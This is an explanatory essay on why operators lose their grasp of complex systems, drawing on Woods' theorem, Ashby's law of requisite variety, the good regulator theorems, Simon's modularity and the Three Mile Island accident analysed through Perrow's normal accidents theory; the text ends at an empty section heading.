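# Why operators lose their grasp of complex systems and their ability to adjust them

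## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Power stations, airliners, electricity grids and large websites depend on people who watch, adjust and repair them. Engineers and psychologists who study this work have argued for decades that these people lose their grasp of a system as it gains parts, connections and automation. They may know each component well and still fail to predict what the components will do together. On most days this does little harm, because written instructions cover the usual problems. When a problem falls outside the instructions, people have to improvise, which requires the understanding they have lost.

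In a harmless example from August 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis kept honking at each other in a San Francisco parking lot. The company had recently programmed them to honk if another car reversed too close, to prevent low-speed collisions. The lot was beside a condo building, and the taxis manoeuvred around one another there at all hours. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), a neighbour named Randol White described two weeks of honking, often in the middle of the night. His video showed more than two dozen of the taxis in the lot. Waymo told CBS News that the feature worked well in the city but that the company "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots", and it changed the software.

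No car had broken down, and the honking rule was easy to learn. The noise was an example of whole-system behaviour, which is what a system does when its parts, automation, users and surroundings act together, rather than what each part does alone.

An operator is a person who runs, supervises or repairs a working system, such as a reactor crew member, a pilot, a grid controller or a website's on-call engineer. Operators rely on a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. They act on this model even where it is wrong. In *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I*, Edward Cochran, who worked at Honeywell, gives the example of a tank whose level is too high and an operator who leaves off the pump that would lower it because they don't know what the pump does. Cochran blames the way the operator learned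 the system, since the operator acted sensibly given their understanding of it.

Such gaps have ordinary causes. As Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) explain in *Behind Human Error*, people build their models from the behaviour they happen to see, borrow from older devices that look similar, and fill in the rest themselves. When a device looks simple, they don't realise that anything is missing. Sticking to a few familiar methods then keeps the gaps hidden, sometimes until an unusual situation forces the operator to do something unfamiliar.

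A procedure is a response written in advance for a person or a machine to carry out, so Waymo's honking rule counts as one. An unanticipated event is a situation that the procedures, automation and training did not provide for, whether or not it surprises the operator. An engine failure may shock a pilot even though the manual covers it, and a veteran may immediately recognise a fault that no manual mentions. The SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of internet companies and Ohio State University researchers, distinguish two kinds of surprise in the report of their 2017 workshop on coping with complexity. Situational surprise is compatible with what people already believed about how things work, while fundamental surprise refutes those beliefs, so people have to rebuild the model they are using to handle the event.

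### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. As a system gains parts, the number of ways in which the parts can affect one another grows faster than the number of parts.
2. An operator learns how the whole behaves only from the situations that come up in work or training.
3. The system keeps changing, so some of what the operator has learned stops being true.
4. The operator's mental model therefore covers a shrinking share of what can happen.
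5. People write procedures for the scenarios they foresee.
6. Some events fall outside those scenarios.
7. To meet such an event the operator must work out what is going on and devise a response, and both tasks draw on the mental model whose coverage has shrunk.

Operators learn from theory as well as from the situations they meet. An engineer who has never seen a particular tank fill with both inlet valves open can add the two flow rates and predict how long it will take. So the premise that operators learn only from experience is too strong. The argument needs a weaker premise, that theory does not cover enough to make up for missing experience. Whether this is true depends on the system.

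Change may matter more than size in making a system hard to understand. Cochran defines complexity by how many components a system has, how many changes are possible, how those changes affect one another and how quickly the effects spread. Cochran argues that people can often learn a complicated system that does not change, but that difficulty "increases exponentially" once its parts can change their behaviour. Cochran gives no measurements for the exponential increase, so the claim is best read as an experienced engineer's judgment. It concerns parts that behave differently from one moment to the next. Engineers who modify a system add another kind of change, which makes once-correct knowledge out of date.

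As for procedures, the SNAFUcatchers found that checklists and decision trees that seem clear in the office may be unhelpful or even misleading during real events. They add that engineers usually configure monitoring tools to collect data about the problems they expect. An operator facing an unanticipated event may therefore lack the relevant measurement as well as the written response. (Control theory has its own account of why a fixed stock of responses runs out, under the name of requisite variety.)

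### How fast the possibilities grow

The first premise is that the number of combinations and possible states in a system grows faster than the number of components. A system of *n* components, each either on or off, contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. It has 2ⁿ possible states, since every added component doubles the number.

| Components | Pairs | Triples | States | Time to see every state, at one a minute |
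| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 | about 17 hours |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 | about 2 years |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion | about 2.1 million years |

Going from twenty components to forty multiplies the number of pairs by about four, triples by nearly nine, and states by more than a million. An operator who works forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for thirty years works 3.6 million minutes. If the system enters a different state every minute, that is enough time to see every state of the twenty-component system three times, but only about one in 300,000 states of the forty-component system.

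A single pair of interacting rules can be enough to cause trouble. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post by the biologist Michael Eisen that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes two booksellers who priced the same out-of-print book by formula. Each day, one set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because it did not own a copy and would have to buy one. Each formula makes sense alone. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so every round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and at that rate a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds. Inspecting either formula alone would not reveal the spiral, but anyone who had both could find it with a calculator.

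The state count nevertheless greatly overstates the difficulty. Many states are equivalent for the operator's purposes. If ten of the twenty components are indicator lamps that affect nothing else, only 1,024 combinations matter. Other states never occur. For example, a mechanical interlock that stops two valves from being open together removes a quarter of the total. Keeping parts separate reduces the number most. If the twenty components form four groups of five, and no group influences another, an operator has to learn only 32 states for each group, or 128 in all, which takes just over two hours at one a minute. Engineers design systems in modules partly for this reason. But a single link that makes two of the groups depend on each other raises the number from 128 to 1,088, and an operator who does not know about the link has no reason to look for the other 960.

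Theory also reduces the burden. In a formal version of the counting argument in *The Limits of Phenomenology* (2013), an investigator who relies on observation alone needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the amount of information required to describe the conditions affecting the system. Twenty on/off components take twenty bits to describe, so they have two-to-the-twentieth possible states. A theory that predicts unseen cases from seen ones removes most of this work, but the paper cautions that people's ability to check the theory against observation remains limited.

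The count also leaves out the order and timing of events and continuously varying quantities such as temperature, so it can be too low as well as too high. The count does show that nobody can learn a large system by experiencing everything it might do. How much of the system an operator fails to understand depends on how regular and separable it is, which cannot be determined by counting its parts.

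### Woods' theorem

The best-known statement of the claim is Woods' theorem, which says that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one agent's model of it "decreases rapidly". David Woods is an American psychologist who worked on control-room equipment for power plants at Westinghouse from 1979 to 1988 and then moved to Ohio State University. Writers trace the theorem to his 1988 chapter "Coping with complexity", in a volume on tasks, errors and mental models.

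Software engineers have done more to make the sentence famous. The SNAFUcatchers' report, which Woods supervised, opens with it and lists the 1988 chapter in its references, but gives no derivation. Richard Cook, a physician and safety researcher, repeated it in ACM Queue in 2019, citing the report rather than the chapter. The blog post *Wood's theorem* (2019) credits it to "David Woods '88" and recommends splitting large programs into small separate services as a remedy. Splitting a program makes each part easier to understand, but it may do little to make the whole easier to understand, since someone still has to understand the connections among the services.

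Despite its name, the statement is an empirical generalisation with no proof. Proving it would require definitions of complexity and accuracy, and a rate for "rapidly". Taken literally, it also has counterexamples. If a company goes from ten identical, independent machines to a thousand, its system is bigger and, on some definitions, more complex, but the engineer's model of it may be as accurate as before. The statement is more plausible for systems whose new parts differ from the old ones and interact with them. It also concerns only a single agent, which leaves open what a team can know by pooling several partial models.

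Cook gives a reason to believe it. No model of a large, quickly changing system can be both complete and up to date. Suppose an engineer can study five components a day, and each component stays the same for forty days before someone changes it. The engineer can then have a current picture of at most 5 × 40 = 200 components. That covers all of a 200-component system but only a fifth of a 1,000-component one. If the components change twice as often, the limit drops to 100. Under these assumptions, the share of a system beyond this limit that the engineer can keep up with is inversely proportional to the system's size and rate of change. This decline is much more gradual than the explosion in the number of states.

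Woods's colleagues report that people cope better than all this might suggest. Cook thinks software engineers do keep pace, though only just, partly because the people repairing a system often built it and can read its source code. The engineer John Allspaw, who founded a consultancy with Woods and Cook, makes a similar point in Google's *A conversation with John Allspaw at SREcon Part 1*. He thinks any map of such a system would be out of date by the time someone obtained it, but "we're still good, shockingly, at understanding it".

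### Three readings of the claim

"Operators lose their grasp" can mean that they understand less in absolute terms, that they understand a smaller share of the system, or that they control it less well. People on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings, though evidence for one is often not evidence for another. When a system grows from 200 components to 1,000, an engineer who can keep up with 200 still understands as much as before, but that is now a fifth of the system instead of all of it. The component counts alone don't show whether control also gets worse and the service fails more often.

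To show an absolute fall in operators' understanding, a researcher would have to give comparable operators the same test before and after a system grew or gained automation, and find lower scores afterwards. Asking operators how well they understand the system is not enough, because people are often unaware of what they are missing. Simulators work better. Woods and colleagues describe sessions in which unusual situations exposed gaps in pilots' knowledge of their cockpit automation, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such a result shows a gap at one moment, so researchers would need to repeat the tests over the years to show a decline.

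A relative fall is harder to measure because the operator's knowledge has to be compared with some total. The raw number of states is a bad choice, for the reasons already given. A researcher might instead give operators the starting conditions of a sample of real incidents they had not heard of, ask what would happen next, and track the proportion of correct answers as the system grew. The sample would need to give proper weight to rare events with severe consequences, which are the subject of the argument but have the fewest examples.

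Worse control would show up in how often unanticipated events lead to harm, how much harm they do and how long recovery takes, measured per flight or per hour of operation. Overall accident rates can mislead, because better automation may prevent so many foreseen failures that the total falls even while operators handle unforeseen ones less well than their predecessors did. A bad outcome does not by itself show that operators misunderstood the system, since the event may have moved too fast for anyone to respond or the instruments may have failed. The clearest evidence would come from comparing operators who diagnosed an event correctly with others who faced the same event and did not.

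If its premises hold, the numbered argument supports only the relative reading. An absolute fall in understanding needs another cause, and the leading candidate is automation that removes the practice through which operators used to learn. Control gets worse only if unanticipated events are frequent or severe enough, and handling them depends enough on the operator's understanding, to outweigh any safety gains from the added parts and automation.

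## Why a fixed set of responses meets a limit: control theory from 1956

Procedures cover the scenarios their writers foresaw, but unforeseen events also occur. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined this problem precisely in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of different responses that a controller, whether a person, a machine or a written set of rules, needs to hold a system steady.

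Ashby treated control as a game played on a table. A disturbance picks a row, the controller sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds the outcome. As an example, take a tank whose level can surge by any whole number of centimetres from 1 to 12, and an operator whose drain has three settings. Four of the twelve rows look like this:

| Surge | Drain shut | Drain half open (−4 cm) | Drain fully open (−8 cm) | Setting that leaves +1 to +4 cm |
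| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cm | +1 | −3 | −7 | shut |
| 5 cm | +5 | +1 | −3 | half open |
| 9 cm | +9 | +5 | +1 | fully open |
| 12 cm | +12 | +8 | +4 | fully open |

No column contains the same level twice, which reflects Ashby's assumption that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. A given final level, say +1 cm, therefore appears at most once in each of the three columns, so at most three surges can end there. Twelve surges then need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 levels. The operator can achieve four here by keeping every final level between +1 and +4 cm. Bringing all twelve surges to one level would take twelve drain settings.

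In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes. An awkward table can make things worse than this, but no table that meets the assumption can make them better. Ashby usually wrote the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses)

With base-2 logarithms, the tank example gives about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The law follows from counting and doesn't depend on physics, so an invention can change the table but can't break the law.

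### What follows for a rulebook

If each surge needs a different drain setting, a rulebook with twelve settings can bring at most twelve surges to the same level. The claim about procedures is true to that extent, but the limit applies equally to a human expert who chooses from a fixed set of responses. Improvising overcomes it only by adding a new response.

An operator with enough responses can still lose control if they can't tell which disturbance has occurred. For example, if the drain has twelve settings but the gauge reads only "low", "medium" or "high", with four surges in each band, the operator has to use the same setting for all four surges in a band. Those surges then end at four different water levels, and nine of the settings are no use. Ashby also proved a version of the law that covers this case, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the outcome is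 at least the entropy of the disturbance minus the information that the response carries about the disturbance.

The assumption about columns often fails, though, and the limit is then less strict. If the tank has an overflow pipe at +1 cm, every surge ends at that level with the drain shut, so one response handles all twelve disturbances. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which makes many kinds of bites and blows harmless in the same way, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust differently. If up to *k* disturbances can share an outcome under one response, the bound drops to *D*/(*kR*), which with the overflow pipe is 12/(12 × 1) = 1. Shutting down a machine works the same way, as do nuclear emergency procedures that respond to symptoms whatever their cause. The operator also may not need to hold the level at a single value. If any level from +1 to +4 cm is safe, three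 drain settings are enough even without the overflow pipe.

A rulebook can also produce many more responses than it has lines. "Drain until the level is back to normal" is one line, but it produces a different draining time for each surge, including surges nobody anticipated. This is feedback control, which corrects a deviation after it appears. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *How can we think the complex?*, argue that the cause of a deviation doesn't matter as long as the controller has some way to counteract it. A central bank can usually cool an overheating economy by raising interest rates, whatever caused the overheating. They add that the controller has to correct the problem before it grows, and still needs a broad enough range of actions and the knowledge of which to use.

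Another drawback of feedback is that it can't act until an error has occurred. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. Normally, though, the cow's skin senses the cold air and its body starts to warm up before the blood temperature changes. Acting on causes can in principle remove the error completely, while acting on errors always leaves some. The outcome of an unanticipated event therefore depends heavily on whether the system can tolerate an error long enough for somebody to correct it.

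The law therefore adds only a conditional claim to the wider argument, that a fixed set of responses is insufficient if the disturbances that need separate treatment outnumber the responses. Whether growth causes this depends on the system, since new parts often come with new controls, and the law does not describe how the two numbers change over time.

### Does a good controller need a model?

The title of the 1970 paper makes a bolder claim, and people have often quoted it as proof that nobody can control what they do not understand. Conant and Ashby describe a system with a set of states *S*, a regulator with a set of responses *R*, and an outcome that depends on the two together. They count the regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as it can be. Two equally frequent outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47, and a single constant outcome has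 0. (This criterion rewards only constancy. A regulator that wrecks the plant every single time also scores 0.)

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators chooses its response by a fixed rule from the state of the system. Suppose that in some state a best regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not one of the best. Hence all the responses a best regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest. The result is a function from states to responses, which they call a model.

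Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" ever to appear on a mathematics paper. A regulator that only copies the state of the system would count as a model of it. So would a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above, though it cannot predict the temperature a minute ahead. A printed list that pairs every alarm with a button would count as a model of the plant, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the person using the list needs to understand the plant. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. Conant and Ashby add that if the system slowly changes, the regulator's rule has to change with it, which matters more for operators.

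In Wentworth's repair, the regulator sees some data, keeps a summary, and only later learns which decision it has to make. For example, a night shift might leave the day shift a note about a possible leak. On some nights the readings make a leak 10 percent likely, and on others 30 percent. If the day shift only ever has to decide whether to shut down, and should do so above 50 percent, the note can read "keep running" in both cases. But if the day shift might also have to decide whether to send an inspector, which is worthwhile above 20 percent, the note has to distinguish the two cases. With enough possible decisions, the note has to contain the probability itself.

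Wentworth proves something close to this. If the regulator makes the best possible decisions, stores as little as it can, and may later face a rich enough variety of decisions, then its summary of the data must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's states given that data, which is a model in a much more ordinary sense. The result also explains why a plain rule is enough when people know in advance which decision is coming. Strictly, it applies only to ideal regulators, and operators neither decide perfectly nor store the minimum.

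Artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform well with no model that anyone can find in them. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can still interpret a successful regulator as if it had a model. This result concerns how people may describe a controller and does not establish that the controller contains anything resembling a mental model.

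### Changed conditions and new goals

Two later theorems connect models with adaptability more directly. Both come from research on artificial agents, but the mathematics does not depend on what the agent is made of.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it decides nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of changes to its environment. Their example of such a change is a doctor moving to a ward where the patients have all received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to judge who is most at risk without experimenting on anyone. A causal model covers what happens when someone intervenes, as well as what tends to occur together. An operator may know that an alarm and high pressure go together, for instance, without knowing whether disconnecting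 the alarm would affect the pressure.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. It mixes two changes in varying proportions until the agent's preferred decision flips. The proportion at which it flips gives information about the probabilities in the environment, and enough of these proportions determine all the causal structure relevant to the agent's objective. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

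The assumptions are demanding. The agent must know what has changed and cope with changes to every relevant variable, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The agent's decision also must not affect the environment, which rules out most of what an operator does, since opening a valve changes the plant. Richens and Everitt adopted this last condition mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that they could drop it.

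Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions that change the surroundings. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* successive sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

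√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, such as making a sticky valve open at most *k* times in a series of attempts or making it open more than *k* times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two, and the value of *k* at which its choice switches shows how often the valve opens.

With δ = 0.1 and a valve that opens half the time, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If *P* is 0.01, the permitted error at 51 steps is 0.02, twice the probability, so the theorem allows an agent to ignore the event altogether. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such unlikely transitions, which is a large gap for people interested in unusual accidents.

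In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent doesn't need a model if it only has to get the next step right. An operator who only carries out the next line of a procedure is in roughly this position.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, that the probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. In real plants, gauges can be faulty, engineers modify the plant, and operators cannot restore a melted reactor. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the need for full observation and extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, but keeps the other two assumptions.

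These theorems imply that an agent with a poor model must do badly at some goal or after some change, which supports the link between understanding and improvisation. They don't show which goal or change, and an operator with a patchy model may get through a whole career without meeting it. They also don't require the agent to be able to explain its model, or even to plan with one, since the information may exist only in its pattern of choices. Richens and colleagues find that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. This is a problem for operators because a serious fault usually changes the environment.

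### Simon's objection: weakly connected modules

Even if good control needs a good model, a bigger system need not be harder to model. The best theoretical reason for thinking so comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. It argues that most complex systems consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest of the system. Simon calls such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only through some overall effect, such as an average or a total.

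Simon's example is a well-insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, while differences between rooms halve every two days. After eight hours, a 10-degree difference between two cubicles in the same room has shrunk to 0.04 degrees, but a 10-degree difference between two rooms is still 8.9 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough, however many cubicles each room has.

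In the same way, an operator who looks after a module of ten components must understand 45 pairs of components, plus the overall effect of everything outside the module. If the plant grows from 10 such modules to 100, the total number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 499,500, but this operator still has 45 pairs and one overall effect to understand. A colleague who coordinates the modules can also group them in tens and handle 45 pairs at each level, so neither of them has to deal with the rapid growth in the number of possible states.

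Modules also get around Ashby's limit with relatively few rules. Ten separate tanks, each with twelve possible surges, can face about 62 billion combinations. Ten rulebooks of twelve lines each, 120 lines in all, cover every combination because the right setting for one tank does not depend on the other nine.

Simon thinks large systems tend to be modular because otherwise nobody would manage to finish them. In his parable, two watchmakers make watches of 1,000 parts, and each has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. The other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption, and Simon estimates that he takes about 4,000 times as long. If the time spent on successful assemblies is also counted, the ratio is nearer 2,000. The parable explains why modular systems get built, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay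 modular while they are running.

Parts of a system can stop being modular when they all share something. Suppose the ten tanks empty into a common pipe that can carry the flow from six. The 120 lines work, perhaps for years, on every day with six surges or fewer. On the first day with seven, they fail together, though each line is as correct as before. Simon found a similar exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. The separation can also break down over time. Links too weak to matter within an hour may dominate over a week, and an operator who has learned to ignore them may not recognise a slow drift that began in somebody else's module.

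Simon concedes that near-decomposability is a strong property that few conceivable systems have, though many natural systems do. Simon also leaves open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they fail to notice or understand whatever isn't. Operators face a similar problem in practice, because a plant's diagrams show the connections its designers intended. If a diagram shows no line between two electrical cabinets, an operator can reasonably treat them as independent, but a burst pipe can soak both and make them fail together.

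## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents, from 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The people in the control room did not realise it for more than two hours, and over half of the reactor's core melted. They were licensed and trained, and had hundreds of instruments, but they misunderstood the state of the plant. Two of the main theories of accidents in complex systems offer explanations for how this can happen.

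### What the crew could see

The reactor heated water under high pressure. That water passed its heat to a separate supply, the feedwater, which boiled and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the reactor's cooling system, held water with steam above it. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so operators used the level in this tank to judge how much water the cooling system contained.

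At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and the relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction, though radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent as much heat as the reaction had. All this followed the design. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stayed open.

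A light on the panel showed that the valve's opening mechanism no longer had power, so the crew assumed the valve had shut. The company had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the panel, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Frederick later told the presidential commission on the accident that the rising level had made the emergency flow seem excessive. The operators had been trained never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because the pressure is hard to control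 without the steam cushion.

The level was rising because the system was losing water. The open valve had lowered the pressure, and water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure. Five and a half minutes in, steam bubbles began to form in the reactor's cooling water and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The crew took the high reading as proof that there was plenty of water and began to drain off more.

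In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. At full flow, the emergency pumps would have supplied about three times as much water as was being lost, but after Frederick cut the flow they supplied less than a third of the water being lost. If the crew had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience, even if nobody had found the open valve.

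The accident only partly fits the argument about procedures and improvising. The automatic response was a procedure, and it was adequate for the leak even though nobody had diagnosed it. The crew overrode the response by applying a rule that made sense in other situations. They needed a better mental model mainly to see that they should not intervene.

The crew had many other clues. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the second operator, said afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Eight minutes in, the crew found that closed valves were blocking the emergency feedwater, and Faust opened them. The blockage did not significantly affect the damage, but it took up the crew's attention. At 4:11 an alarm showed high water in the sump of the reactor building. Shortly after 5:00 the main cooling pumps started to shake because they were pumping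 steam along with water. The crew followed their training and shut off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

The best clue that the relief valve was open was the temperature of the drain pipe below it. Operators were supposed to treat 200°F as a sign of an open valve under one emergency procedure, and to close a backup valve at 130°F under another. But a valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of around 200°F. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F, although Zewe recalled about 230°F, and he thought it was still hot from the valve's brief opening. The written rules were correct for a plant in good repair, but in this one the leak had reduced, in Ashby's terms, the information that a hot pipe carried about whether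 the relief valve was open.

George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw a very high level together with low pressure, a combination he had never seen before. The crew had never seen it either, in the plant or in the simulator. During a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the backup valve was shut. The crew shut it at 6:22.

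It is still unclear who thought of closing the valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and also that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to do. Possibly nobody had diagnosed the leak before it ended. The crew then kept the emergency pumps below full flow for almost another hour, so they evidently still did not understand the condition of the core.

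### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, the operators saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the emergency water. But they recognised the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so the core was unharmed.

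Several people understood what this meant. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, asked the company in a report how operators would respond if the water level rose while pressure fell. The company took nine months to reply. It never told its other customers about the concern, or that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

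News from other plants also travelled slowly within Three Mile Island. Technical analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports, summaries could take months to reach the person in the training department who reviewed them, and operators got a single two-hour class on the subject each year. Mike Derivan, who had been a shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, learned about the Three Mile Island accident from television. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he describes a "gut-wrenching" reaction and disbelief that people at the other plant did not know what had happened at Davis-Besse.

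Some people in the industry had therefore anticipated the event, though the control room crew had not. Most of what the crew lacked was a single instruction to keep adding water if the pressure was falling, even though the level was rising. This weakens the argument that the accident shows the plant was too complex to understand, since at least two engineers had understood the relevant part of it from their desks.

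### Perrow's two dimensions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better communication would not have been enough, and explained why in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory, as he summarises it in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, is that nothing people design and run is perfect, so small failures keep occurring. Now and then, two or more of them interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no procedure covers, defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, however rarely it happens.

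In this theory, how prone a system is to such accidents depends on its interactive complexity and how tightly coupled it is. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see at the time. It is higher when unrelated parts sit close together or share a supply, when there are feedback loops, and when operators depend on indirect readings such as the pressurizer level. It is high in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, and low in an assembly line, where a fault in the middle is unlikely to interact with a fault near the end. Perrow calls systems with little interactive complexity linear. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. The steps cannot wait or change order, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided.

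| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities |

A dam can fail fast, but people can understand why. A university produces unexpected interactions all the time, but a dean can reverse a bad decision the next week. Operators of systems in the top right corner, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, face a puzzle and have no time to solve it. Neither property depends simply on the number of parts, so the theory avoids the weakness of the argument from the number of possible states. Under this theory, systems can also get safer as they develop. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and separation rules and narrow air routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control.

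Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, the indicator light. Any one alone would have been easy to handle. Perrow's account may overstate how much the equipment failures interacted, because the blocked feedwater made no significant difference to the outcome. The core melted because a valve stuck open and the crew, misled about the plant's condition by the light and a gauge, cut the emergency water.

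Perrow also argues that tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. A tightly coupled system needs centralised control, because events move too fast for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But a complex system needs decentralised control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. An organisation can hardly do both, and Perrow sees no clear solution short of an extensive and inefficient redesign.

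The dilemma is plausible, but Three Mile Island illustrates it poorly. The operators were free to act and did so within minutes. They misread the equipment even though they were as close to it as anyone. By Perrow's own account, the insight that saved the rest of the core came from someone who had just arrived. The newcomer may have found it easier to drop an explanation after not having spent two hours defending it, and neither centralising nor decentralising authority brings in someone with a fresh view.

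### Organisations that seem to escape

From the late 1980s a group of researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of power grids. They credited the good records of these high reliability organisations to agreement on safety as a goal, constant training, learning from near misses, and backup equipment and people. In answer to Perrow's dilemma, their colleague Karl Weick argued that if everyone shares the same culture and assumptions, people far from the centre will make the decisions the centre would have made.

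Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object to how organisations are judged highly reliable. Roberts had proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. A plant that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it could have an accident every day and still count as highly reliable. Dulac and colleagues want to compare accident rates for similar activities instead, and note that landings on aircraft carriers, a favourite example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate.

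They also deny that these organisations ran the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote that people in such organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, and its engineers had known for two decades that foam came off the external tank but did not fully understand why.

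If this is right, we can learn little from the organisations studied about complex, tightly coupled systems, though they do support the view that people can keep a good grasp of a large operation whose technology changes slowly. But if interactive complexity means that people cannot fully understand the interactions, then any system that its operators understand well is by definition not complex. No well-run organisation could then count as evidence against Perrow's theory, which weakens the objection.

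### Sagan, Hopkins and the problem of measurement

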